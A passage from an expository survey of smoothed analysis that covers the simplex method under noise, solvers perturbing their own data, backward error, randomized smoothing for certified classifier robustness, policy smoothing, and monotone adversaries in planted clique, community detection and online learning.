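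$$\pm\,\varepsilon_2\,\varepsilon_3 \cdots \varepsilon_{30},$$

with one change of sign for each of these variables that sits at its ceiling. Changing every non-zero coefficient by up to 10% changes the size of this product but never its sign, and Bland's rule looks only at the sign. It still takes $2^{30} - 1$ steps.

So the cube is brittle among all linear programs but not among programs with the same zeros, which seems the more relevant neighborhood. However, the example uses Bland's rule, while the smoothed theorem is about the shadow vertex rule, so it doesn't show that the shadow vertex rule would be slow under the same noise. Hosseini (2026), in *U-Examples*, attributes the slow runs to a misdirected rule rather than a hard problem, since the best corner is next to the starting one. Natural random pivot rules take only about quadratically many steps on the cube. One could therefore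 still call the slow runs brittle because they depend on one particular rule, but that kind of brittleness doesn't concern noise in the data.

Noise also breaks exact equalities, another weakness that Spielman and Teng pointed out. Their model contains only inequalities, so an equation such as "shipments in equal shipments out" must become two inequalities with the same limit. Adding independent noise to only those two limits makes the inequalities contradict each other half the time. With twenty such equations, the chance that no pair is contradictory is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The theorem then mostly bounds the time needed to discover that a program has no solution.

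Less obvious coincidences occur in NETLIB, a standard collection of test programs. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) examines NETLIB programs whose constraints together force some variables to equal zero, which makes the feasible region flat. Spielman and Teng partly addressed flat regions. Their bound on the size of the shadow still holds if the noise keeps the feasible region inside the same flat surface, but they could not say what happens to the rest of the proof.

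### Solver manuals ask for precise data

Manuals advise users to enter whole numbers where possible and otherwise to prefer double precision to single precision, which keeps about seven digits. If $\sigma$ were the size of the rounding error and the smoothed bound were a prediction, the advice would be to round more coarsely, because the bound falls as $\sigma$ grows. Rounding errors in single precision are about $5 \times 10^8$ times larger than in double precision, so a bound proportional to $\sigma^{-1/2}$ would be about 23,000 times smaller.

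Part of this conflict is only apparent. Lowering the upper bound on the number of steps does not mean that the number itself falls, especially on programs that were never close to the bound. The theorem is also about pivot steps in exact arithmetic, while the manuals address numerical trouble. Suppose two constraints have coefficients (1/3, 1) and (1, 3), so their boundary lines are parallel. If someone types 0.333 for 1/3, the lines cross at some distant point. A solver may treat that crossing as a possible corner and lose many digits of accuracy in computing it.

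A more basic problem with interpreting the noise as rounding error is that rounding is not random. Computers store 0, 1 and 1/4 exactly, so the cube with a tilt of 1/4 reaches the solver unchanged. Solvers also delete very small coefficients. Gurobi treats anything below $10^{-13}$ as zero and HiGHS anything below $10^{-9}$, so both would remove noise of size $10^{-16}$ on the zero coefficients before the first pivot step.

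### One constraint in PILOT4

PILOT4 is a NETLIB program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −84.644257, and requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, took the optimal solution and changed each of these untidy coefficients independently by up to 0.1%. The old solution then violated the constraint half the time, and in 18% of the draws it fell short by more than 150% of the limit. They give the mean violation as 125%, which fits their other figures only if it averages over the draws that broke the constraint. (*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* quotes it as 150%.)

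The sensitivity comes from cancellation. At the old solution, seven terms with untidy coefficients add up to about −104,935, and one term with a coefficient of exactly 1 contributes 104,958. The limit applies to their sum, which is only about 23. The largest untidy term is about −53,661, so changing it by 0.1% moves the sum by about 54.

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Bach and her coauthors assume that whoever built the model did so sensibly, so the coefficients must be accurate and are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys. Ben-Tal and colleagues expect such coefficients, which usually describe technology or forecast demand, to be accurate to only three or four digits, so they conclude that the old solution is practically meaningless.

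The value −0.946049 appears twice in the constraint, which hints at dependence. The two entries very likely come from one number, and independent noise would make them differ. Ben-Tal and colleagues also found that, for every NETLIB program they studied, making the solution withstand 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%. A model with inaccurate coefficients can therefore still be useful, which weakens the case for inferring that a sensibly built model is accurate.

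A change in the solution doesn't imply a change in running time. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that one can give a distribution for the true data given the recorded data, but they allow that it might make sense to give one for the recorded data given the true data, which is all that smoothed analysis needs. PILOT4 doesn't rule out treating the noise as measurement error if the errors are roughly independent. If they aren't, a better model would add noise to the underlying quantities, such as a fuel price that enters forty coefficients, and carry it through to the coefficients. The existing proofs don't cover that model because they need independent randomness in each constraint.

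### How far the general defenses reach

A smoothed bound holds for every base input, so using it doesn't require knowing the distribution of real inputs. The distribution of the noise still matters, though.

Some results hold for many kinds of noise. Manthey and Röglin point out that in the density-cap model, the adversary can choose even the type of noise. Dadush and Huiberts' simplex analysis also covers Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise does. Bürgisser and Amelunxen allow an even wider class, but their result is for interior-point methods, and they still perturb each constraint independently.

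These results change the shape of the noise, but none of them lets a zero coefficient in a linear program stay exactly zero. A coefficient that is certain to be zero has no finite density, so it violates any cap $\varphi$ on the density. The defense therefore addresses doubts that errors follow a bell curve, but does little to justify adding noise to the zeros.

The noise model matches real inputs much better outside linear programming. The knapsack proof needs noise only on the weights or the profits, not on the structure of the problem. In k-means, the noise model is plausible because the data points are often physical measurements with an error in every coordinate. The explanation's weakness there is the enormous bound. Manthey and Röglin say that smoothed results are often "more qualitative than quantitative".

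### By-the-book analysis

Bach and her coauthors propose an alternative called by-the-book analysis, named after the textbooks on how to implement the simplex method. They first read the source code of two open-source solvers, Glop and HiGHS, studied the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. They then wrote down a mathematical model of both the inputs and the algorithm, and finally proved a bound. This order rules out finding a convenient parameter first and looking for reasons to believe in it afterward.

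The observations include details that theorists usually leave out. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, typically up to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$. According to Gurobi's manual, non-zero coefficients should be between $10^{-3}$ and $10^6$. Solvers also perturb their own data, and *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* uses this to derive a polynomial bound without perturbing the constraint coefficients, including the zeros.

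One assumption is that the feasible region's mean width is not too large. Mean width is the distance between two parallel planes that just enclose the region, averaged over random directions. Bach and her coauthors estimated it by sampling 100 directions for each program in two benchmark collections. In MIPLIB 2017, at least 165 of the 186 usable programs had a mean width below 10,000. In NETLIB, 40 of 58 did, and six exceeded a million. They suspect that the very wide programs use badly chosen units, but they have not checked this. They also measured the programs as users wrote them, before a solver rescales them.

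They departed from their own method by switching from the diameter of the region to its mean width during the proof, because mean width gave stronger bounds and was easier to measure. Their model also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, which solvers rarely use. It is still unknown whether programs with a large mean width take more pivot steps. Unlike the noise assumption in smoothed analysis, this can be tested, because anyone can estimate a program's mean width but $\sigma$ can't be determined from the program.

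### What evidence would count

Speed alone is poor evidence that smoothed analysis explains why an algorithm is fast. When the bound is a million times higher than the usual number of steps, almost any running time is compatible with it. Testing the mechanism is more informative. The simplex proof relies on noise leaving some slack, at each corner, in the constraints that don't define that corner. One could measure this slack along the path the method takes through benchmark linear programs. If the slack is often exactly zero and the method is still fast, noise in the data doesn't explain the speed.

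A little evidence of this kind comes from a 1998 thesis in which Fischer drew shadows of NETLIB programs. For one program, scagr25, he drew shadows on both a fixed plane and a partly random one. The theory behind the newest bounds implies that on a partly random plane, stretches of the outline with many short edges should also curve more. They do in the drawing on the partly random plane, but not in the one on the fixed plane. This is only one program, though, and the randomness is in the choice of plane, not in the data.

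The measurement reading would be easy to test. If measurement error keeps the simplex method fast, slow runs should be more common among linear programs made entirely of exact whole numbers, which contain no such error, than among programs of similar size and structure built from measured data. The manuals' preference for whole numbers suggests otherwise, but it is advice, not a controlled comparison.

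The best test of the brittleness reading would use linear programs from practice that a solver takes unexpectedly long to solve. One could keep their zeros and equations, change the other numbers by realistic amounts, and solve them again. If most became fast, hard inputs would be brittle in the sense that matters to users. If most stayed slow, they would be more like the cube under Bland's rule, and something else would have to explain why ordinary programs are fast.

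## What changes when the algorithm adds the noise itself?

Nobody can determine $\sigma$ from a linear program, and the zeros in real programs contradict the noise that the smoothed theorem assumes. Both difficulties disappear if the algorithm adds the noise itself, because the programmer then chooses the noise's size and distribution instead of making an assumption about the data that could be false. The adversary must still choose the input before the algorithm draws the noise, which now happens automatically because the program perturbs the input only after the user submits it.

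When the algorithm adds the noise itself, a bound on the expected running time for $x$ plus noise holds for every $x$ that meets the theorem's other conditions. But the program then solves the perturbed problem instead of the one the user asked about. Spielman rejected deliberate noise for linear programs because a small perturbation can change the answer a lot on the bad instances. How much the change in problem matters depends on where the noise goes and how exact an answer the user needs.

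### Solvers that loosen their own constraints

Linear programming solvers already give inexact answers, because they accept small violations of the constraints. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* finds a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ in Glop, Gurobi and MOSEK, and $10^{-7}$ in HiGHS.

Solvers also use this leeway to change the problem on purpose. Developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed that all their simplex codes perturb the data, starting with noise in proportion to the tolerance and adding more if the method stalls. When the primal simplex code in HiGHS finds that a point violates a limit, it moves the limit past the point by the tolerance plus a random amount no larger than the tolerance. The usual justification is that when more than $d$ constraints meet at one corner, the method can keep swapping constraints without moving, and noise separates them. Practitioners had also noticed that larger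 perturbations work better, but nobody had a theory of why.

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* supplies one. Its algorithm raises each limit by a random amount between 0 and the tolerance $\tau$, usually close to $\tau/2$, and in the same way loosens the requirement that variables be non-negative. It then follows the shadow vertex rule from a random starting objective, as Bach and Huiberts did. The noise in the limits ensures that most corners on the path have enough slack, and the random objective ensures enough pressure. The coefficients need no noise, so those that are zero stay zero.

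With the same tolerance $\tau$ for the constraints and the objective, the expected number of pivot steps is at most of order

$$d^{3/2}\,\ln n\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{d\,\kappa\,N\ln n}{\tau^2}}.$$

Here $M$ is the mean width of the loosened feasible region, $N$ bounds the size of the objective, and $\kappa$ is the largest condition number of any square system that the constraints can form. The ratio $M/\tau$, the region's width measured in tolerances, matters much more than $N$ and $\kappa$, which appear only inside a logarithm.

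*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* suggests $M \le 1000$, $\tau = 10^{-6}$ and $N < 10^9$ as reasonable values. With these values, 100 variables and 1,000 constraints, its explicit bound for the second phase alone is about $6 \times 10^{11}$ pivot steps, while a real solver would need about a thousand. The suggested limit on the width $M$ seems fair for many programs. In the MIPLIB collection, 111 of the 186 usable programs had a mean width of at most 100, and most were narrower than a unit cube with the same number of variables. A width of a million would raise the bound by a factor of about 32.

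The bound holds for arbitrary inputs, but it is useful only if the region is not too wide compared with the tolerance, so its usefulness depends on the units. For example, measuring a quantity in grams instead of tonnes makes its range a million times larger while the tolerance stays at $10^{-6}$.

Spielman's objection still applies to some programs. Suppose we maximize $x$ subject to $10^{-6}x \le y$ and $y \le 0$. The exact answer is $x = 0$, but loosening the second constraint by $10^{-6}$ allows $x = 1$. But a solver with that tolerance would accept $x = 1$ even without added noise, so the perturbation causes no larger violation than the user already allowed. Finding the exact optimum of such a program requires a different kind of solver.

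The noise also doesn't make every pivot rule fast. On the Klee-Minty cube, loosening the limits slightly changes none of the signs that guide Bland's rule, so it still visits every corner. The theorem needs the random objective as well as the noise.

Besides exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, the model has other features that real solvers lack. It perturbs the limits only once, whereas solvers shift them repeatedly during a run. It draws the noise from a two-sided exponential distribution, while the leading solvers draw it uniformly from an interval. HiGHS perturbs only the objective in advance, and only in the dual version of the method. The bound also suggests that a tolerance 100 times larger could make the method ten times faster, but *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* states that there is no known report of such a large effect. The likely reason for this mismatch is that the proof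 counts only the progress that the noise guarantees at each step and ignores the shape of the region.

The theorem and the November 2026 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture together led Huiberts to conclude that perturbing the limits now "provably" speeds up the simplex method. No method that visits only exact corners is fast on the new polytopes, but the perturbed method takes polynomially many steps because it walks along a slightly different region. The long detours must therefore depend on details smaller than the noise. With a small enough tolerance, those details would survive and the detours would return, which is consistent with a bound that grows as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$.

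### Exact answers to nearby problems

Numerical analysts have long had a name for the error that such a program makes. Suppose it returns a vector $\tilde{x}$ as the solution of the equations $Ax = b$. The forward error is the distance from $\tilde{x}$ to the true solution, relative to the true solution's length. The backward error is the smallest change to $A$, relative to the size of $A$, that would make $\tilde{x}$ exactly right. It equals

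$$\frac{\|A\tilde{x} - b\|}{\|A\|\,\|\tilde{x}\|}.$$

For example, the equations $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$ have the solution (1,1). The answer (2,0) has a forward error of 100%. But it would be exactly right if the coefficient of $x$ in the second equation were 1.00005 instead of 1, so its backward error is only 0.000025. Someone who measured these coefficients to four digits has no reason to prefer (1,1) to (2,0), but if the coefficients are exact, (2,0) is wrong.

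Smoothed analysis suggests that an algorithm can get a small backward error by adding a little random noise to $A$, which makes the matrix unlikely to be nearly singular, and then solving the noisy system accurately. According to *From smoothed analysis to backward error*, this idea has been central to recent algorithms that diagonalize an $n \times n$ matrix in roughly $n^3$ steps, and to faster solvers for sparse systems.

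The idea fails when the algorithm can use the matrix only by multiplying it, or its transpose, by vectors. Such products are often the only practical way to use a very large matrix. Multiplying by $n$ suitable vectors reveals every column, after which the algorithm can solve the system directly, so noise would help only if it let the algorithm use far fewer products. The same November 2026 paper proves that noise chosen without looking at $A$ can't reduce the number below order $n$, because random matrices already require that many. For example, adding Gaussian noise to a random Gaussian matrix just gives another Gaussian matrix. The proof covers every other noise distribution, as long as the noise is at most a constant fraction as large as the matrix, and knowing the noise doesn't help the algorithm. Even getting within 5% of the noisy system's solution takes order $n$ products.

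Perturbations that depend on the matrix do far better. A recent randomized algorithm reaches backward error $\varepsilon$ with order $\log n/\varepsilon$ matrix-vector products. For a million equations and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 1,400 products instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Methods of this kind multiply $b$ repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose, and look for the combination of the resulting vectors with the smallest backward error. The perturbation is whatever change to $A$ would make that combination an exact solution, so the program never has to choose or compute it.

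Randomness remains necessary for general matrices. A deterministic version needs order $\log\kappa/\varepsilon$ products, where $\kappa$ is now the condition number of $A$ and can be exponentially large in $n$. *From smoothed analysis to backward error* proves that every deterministic method needs order $n$ products for some systems. But if the matrix is symmetric (unchanged when its rows and columns are swapped), $5/\varepsilon$ products are enough without randomness, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes 500 products for a matrix of any size.

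An algorithm that controls the perturbation can set the noise level and can also look at the input before choosing the noise. Measurement and rounding errors aren't tailored to the method that will solve the equations, so we can't assume they are in the smoothed model.

### Classifiers that vote on noisy copies

Added noise can also make an answer more stable. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" to a picture. An attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Randomized smoothing turns any such classifier $f$ into one with a provable defense. To label a picture $x$, it makes many copies of $x$, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel in each, runs $f$ on them and returns the most common label.

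Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this procedure. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a noisy copy of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from $x$. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, we have $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$ and $R \approx 1.16$.

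If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the range each. The added noise is much larger and in effect masks the attack. In a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically has a total length of about 194, compared with the certified distance of 1.

The proof asks how much an attacker could gain from a shift $\delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around it, and the shift moves the whole cloud. All we know about $f$ is that it gives the winning label on a region containing a share $p$ of the original cloud. The attacker would like this region to lose as much of the cloud as possible. A standard argument from statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, implies that the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance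 $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the shift, the share of the cloud inside it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < R$. In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the winning label's share from 99% to no less than 91%.

This worst-case guarantee holds for every picture in the ball and comes from averaging over noise. It assumes nothing about the structure of $f$ or where the picture came from. As in smoothed analysis, the noise comes after the picture, and here the program ensures this order by adding the noise itself.

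If $f$ separates two labels by a flat boundary, smoothing leaves $f$ unchanged, and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, $R$ can be smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method gives the same worst-case bound to any two functions with the same average under noise, so it can't give a larger radius to a network that is more stable than $p$ alone would suggest.

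### The cost in accuracy and computing

The smoothed classifier solves a different problem from the original and is less accurate because it receives only noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share it labels correctly when there is no attack.

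| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The other drawback is the amount of computation. A program can't calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it estimates $p$ by counting votes, and the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. If we allow a one in a thousand chance of error and 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Even 100,000 unanimous votes raise the radius only to 1.9. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

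Most recent progress comes from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows $f$ to be any function, including a cleaner followed by a classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges the added noise, so the cleaned pictures differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle this difference gave the best certified accuracy at the time on ImageNet and two collections of smaller pictures.

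Using a single noise level also gives many pictures a smaller radius than they could have, because the best $\sigma$ varies a lot from picture to picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a second network chooses $\sigma$ for each one. An attacker might then shift the picture just enough to change $\sigma$, and the proof works only if $\sigma$ stays constant throughout the certified ball. The method therefore smooths the second network too, certifies its choice in the same way, and uses the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, one of the collections of small pictures, this improved certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1 by 15.6% to 20% over earlier methods with adjustable noise. (These are relative gains, so 20% would turn 40% into 48%.) Each prediction takes about 60% more computing.

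However, reported progress depends on how robustness is measured. Many papers use the average certified radius, where a wrongly labeled picture counts as zero. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a trivial classifier can make this average as large as one likes. For example, a program that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and no attack can change its answer. The paper also found that training methods that raised the average had made networks less robust on difficult pictures.

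None of this has removed the basic trade-off. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes randomized smoothing as certifying only against small attacks while lowering accuracy on legitimate pictures. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so a picture that the classifier mislabels can have a large certified radius too.

### Robustness as a smoothed quantity

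Despite its name, randomized smoothing did not come from Spielman and Teng's work. Its first guarantees used tools from differential privacy, the study of how noise can hide one person's data in a statistic. *Smoothed Robustness Analysis* (Crespo and Teramae, 2024) connects the two with a general framework, inspired by smoothed analysis, that includes randomized smoothing as a special case.

We can see the connection by letting $L$ be 1 where the original classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right, and writing

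$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\; \mathbb{E}_g\big[L(x + \delta + \sigma g)\big].$$

An adversary shifts the picture by up to $r$ to maximize the expected error after random noise is added. Without noise, this maximum is the worst-case error over the ball of radius $r$. With $r = 0$, it is the average-case error under random noise alone. With both, it has the same form as smoothed complexity, except that it measures error instead of running time and the adversary must stay near one picture. If the maximum is below one half, the correct label wins the vote everywhere in the ball.

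The framework also suggests measures other than counting errors, and Crespo's *Trustworthy machine learning* explains why one might want them. Large noise lowers accuracy, but small noise requires exponentially more samples. Certifying a radius of 1.16 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error takes at least 688 unanimous votes at $\sigma = 0.5$, about four million at $\sigma = 0.25$, and more than $10^{31}$ at $\sigma = 0.1$.

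Crespo and Teramae replace the vote with the expected margin, which is how far the network's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. They use networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate as the picture changes. If no score can change by more than one unit per unit of distance, a margin of 1 can't disappear within a distance of 0.5, however small the noise. In tests on small pictures, their approach improved robustness to both attacks and noise. However, the layers that limit the rate of change take too much computing to be practical for the larger networks that harder tasks require.

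### Noise in every observation

A program that plays a game or steers a robot makes a long series of decisions, whereas a classifier makes only one. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) have such a program, called an agent, add fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before it acts. The attacker can alter every observation and adapt to everything that has happened so far, but has a total budget $B$ for the whole game. The squared sizes of the changes can add up to at most $B^2$, so a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 observations allows a change of 0.05 to each.

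The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because the attack in the second round can depend on the agent's first action, which depends on the noise in the first observation. The attack and the noise are no longer independent, so their sum isn't simply a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an adaptive attack does no better than using the entire budget to change a single number in the first observation. That attack is a fixed shift, so the formula for classifiers applies again with $B$ in place of $\|\delta\|$. For example, if an agent with $\sigma = 0.5$ reaches a certain score in 99% of games without an attacker, it reaches that score in at least 91% of games against any attacker with a budget of 0.5.

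The guarantee is for the total score and holds even if individual actions change. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is moving away. Earlier methods certified each action separately, and their guarantee for the total no longer held once a single action could change. In Pong and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the provable minimum score for the smoothed agents was higher than the average score of unprotected agents under a practical attack. The guarantee covers only attacks on what the agent observes, so it does not apply to an attacker who changes the game itself, for example by taking over the opposing player.

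## What if the adversary moves after the noise, or again in every round?

Smoothed guarantees require an unrestricted adversary to move before the noise is added, because otherwise it could cancel the noise. The adversary can move after the random step if rules limit what it may change. Researchers have mostly studied adversaries who may only make changes that seem to help the algorithm.

### Helpful changes that defeat an algorithm

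A clique is a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. The planted clique problem starts with a random network of $n$ nodes, in which each pair is linked with probability 1/2. A clique is then planted by picking $k$ nodes at random and adding every missing link between them. The task is to find those $k$ nodes. Random networks already contain cliques of about $2\log_2 n$ nodes, or 27 nodes when $n$ = 10,000, so the planted clique has to be larger than that to stand out. The known polynomial-time algorithms need $k$ to be much larger, of order $\sqrt{n}$.

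A big enough clique can be found by counting links. With 10,000 nodes and a clique of 1,000, each member has about 5,500 links and every other node has about 5,000, give or take 50. The 1,000 nodes with the most links are almost certainly the clique.

Now suppose an adversary can look at the finished network and delete any links except those inside the clique. Computer scientists call this a monotone adversary because its changes only favor the right answer. The clique stays intact, while rival cliques can only shrink. But if the adversary deletes about 560 of each member's links to outsiders, members and outsiders all have about 4,940 links, and counting links can't tell them apart. If it deletes more, the members have the fewest links, and the counting algorithm returns a group of outsiders.

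The same deletions defeat many spectral methods, which look for the clique in the eigenvectors of the table of links. Semidefinite programming still works for cliques of order $\sqrt{n}$ despite these deletions, according to *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022). A semidefinite program resembles a linear program, but its unknown is a matrix. To find a clique, it gives each pair of nodes a number, which must be zero if the pair has no link, and maximizes the sum of these numbers under a condition that limits the matrix's overall size. If the planted clique is large enough, the best matrix is the one that marks its members. Deleting a link outside the clique forces one more number to be zero, which can rule out other matrices but not this one, so it remains the best.

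Roughgarden's rule of thumb is that spectral algorithms suit purely random models, while semi-random versions of those models seem to require semidefinite programming. There are exceptions, such as a spectral method by Boppana that withstands a monotone adversary (mentioned in *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models*, 2024).

### Overfitting to a random model

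The counting algorithm relies on a fact about link counts that holds in the random model but has little to do with being a clique, so it overfits to the distribution. An average-case guarantee can't reveal this problem, because the algorithm works under the assumed distribution.

In the planted partition problem, two people are linked with probability $p$ if they belong to the same community and with a smaller probability $q$ if they don't, and the task is to recover the communities from the links. A monotone adversary may then add links within communities and remove links between them. *A semidefinite program for unbalanced multisection in the stochastic block model* (2015) describes how this adversary can defeat methods that turn each node into a point and look for clusters of points. It adds links unevenly within a community, which stretches or scatters that community's cluster. The paper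 presents the adversary as a way to "penalize brittle algorithms" and to represent the unpredictability of real data, without suggesting that anyone would tamper with a network this way.

*Multisection in the Stochastic Block Model using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) proves that semidefinite programs still recover the whole partition for any number of communities of the kind it studies. *Exact Label Recovery in Euclidean Random Graphs* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm with the same robustness for two communities whose members also have positions in space.

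But when $p$ and $q$ are so small that one can only hope to classify people better than by guessing, helpful changes make the task harder for every algorithm, however much computing it uses. Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015) showed this in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* In a range of cases, the random network contains just enough information for the task, but the modified network does not. The random model's sharp thresholds therefore depend partly on the model being exactly right. It is less clear whether helpful changes can make a problem slow to solve while leaving enough information to solve it. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (2024) reports that no example is known.

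A more hostile adversary, in a model by Feige and Kilian, also redraws all the links among the nodes outside the clique, so it can build decoy cliques of the same size. With 10,000 nodes and $k$ = 1,000, there is room for nine decoys, and nobody could tell which clique is the original. The algorithm therefore only has to return a short list that includes it. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for $k$ of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ that returns about $n/k$ candidates and succeeds with probability 99%. In *How to hide a clique?* (2020), the adversary sees the random network before deciding where to put the clique. Some cases remain solvable in polynomial time, but others become NP-hard, even though nearly the whole network is still random.

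### Correct examples can mislead a learner

Monotone adversaries also exist in machine learning, where they add correctly labeled examples. The results use the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For instance, a threshold rule labels every number from some value $\theta$ upward "yes" and every smaller number "no". Threshold rules can label a single number either way, but none can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so their VC dimension is 1.

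If a learner sees $n$ independent examples labeled by an unknown rule from a class of VC dimension $d$, the best achievable error on new examples is of order $d/n$. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary inspect these examples and add more, all with correct labels. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, one of the best-known optimal algorithms, can then have an error of 1/4 however large $n$ is, even when $d = 1$. Its guarantee comes from imagining that we hide one example at random and predict it from the others. That argument requires the new example to be interchangeable with the old ones, and it no longer is once the adversary has chosen some of them by looking at the rest.

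Optimal algorithms that take a majority vote among several rules are less affected. The adversary can raise their error to order $d\log(n/d)/n$, sometimes with only a constant number of added examples. Choosing any rule that fits all the examples already has an error of this order, and no number of added examples makes it worse. The true rule always fits, since every label is correct, and the independent examples alone rule out the bad rules with high probability. Semidefinite programming tolerates deleted links for much the same reason, since further changes can only eliminate wrong answers.

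Larsen and colleagues also show that the additions do no harm if the adversary must choose them before seeing the independent examples. They leave open whether some other learner can achieve order $d/n$ against an adversary who sees the examples first.

For a much broader range of statistical tasks, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows how to remove nearly all the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample. The algorithm collects a far larger sample than it needs, lets the adversary corrupt it, and then uses a small random part. The adversary sees every point but can't tell which ones the algorithm will use. The result settled a conjecture from *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021), which had proved it for adversaries that only add points and for one broad class of algorithms.

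The larger sample is polynomial in the original size $n$, but the proven bound grows as $n^4$. If the adversary can only remove points, an algorithm that needs 100 of them would have to collect about $5 \times 10^{11}$ to stay within 0.1 of its original success probability, ignoring constants. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, to estimate how many different values a uniform distribution takes, when there could be up to a million, about a thousand draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because we can estimate the answer from the number of repeated values. An adversary who sees the draws can remove the few repeats, and then we need on the order of a million draws.

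### A game of thresholds

So far, the adversary has acted only once. In online learning, it acts in every round and can react to everything that has happened. In each of $T$ rounds, the adversary presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the number the best single rule in the class would have made on the same rounds.

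Threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1 are one of the simplest classes, yet an unrestricted adversary can make a learner err in every round. It presents 1/2 and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the correct label is yes, the threshold lies in the lower half, and if it is no, the threshold lies in the upper half. The adversary then does the same with the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes and narrowed the threshold down to an interval about a millionth wide, but the next midpoint is just as hard. Some threshold agrees with all the labels, so the regret after $T$ rounds is $T$. Guessing at random only reduces the expected regret to $T/2$.

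Suppose the points are instead independent and uniform. In round $t$, the expected gap between the highest past point labeled "no" and the lowest past point labeled "yes" is at most $2/t$. A learner that fits the past labels can err only when the new point falls in this gap, so its expected number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds is at most 15.

A density-bounded adversary lies between these two extremes. It picks a new probability distribution in every round, but no event can have more than $K$ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. (Most papers call this a σ-smooth adversary and write $1/\sigma$ for $K$, although their σ isn't a standard deviation.) If the reference distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, $K$ equals the density cap $\varphi$, so $K = 100$ lets the adversary put all its probability on any interval of length 0.01. A rare failure that has probability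 $p$ under the reference distribution has probability at most $Kp$ in each round.

The adversary can now start halving but can't keep it up. Suppose the learner always predicts as if the threshold were in the middle of the remaining gap. Every mistake then at least halves the gap, so after $j$ mistakes it is at most $2^{-j}$ wide, and the adversary can hit it with probability at most $K/2^j$ in any round. The expected total number of mistakes is therefore at most

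$$j + \frac{TK}{2^j}$$

for any whole number $j$ we like. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 100$, choosing $j = 17$ gives fewer than 18 mistakes, against 1,000 for the free adversary. In general the bound is about $\log_2(TK)$.

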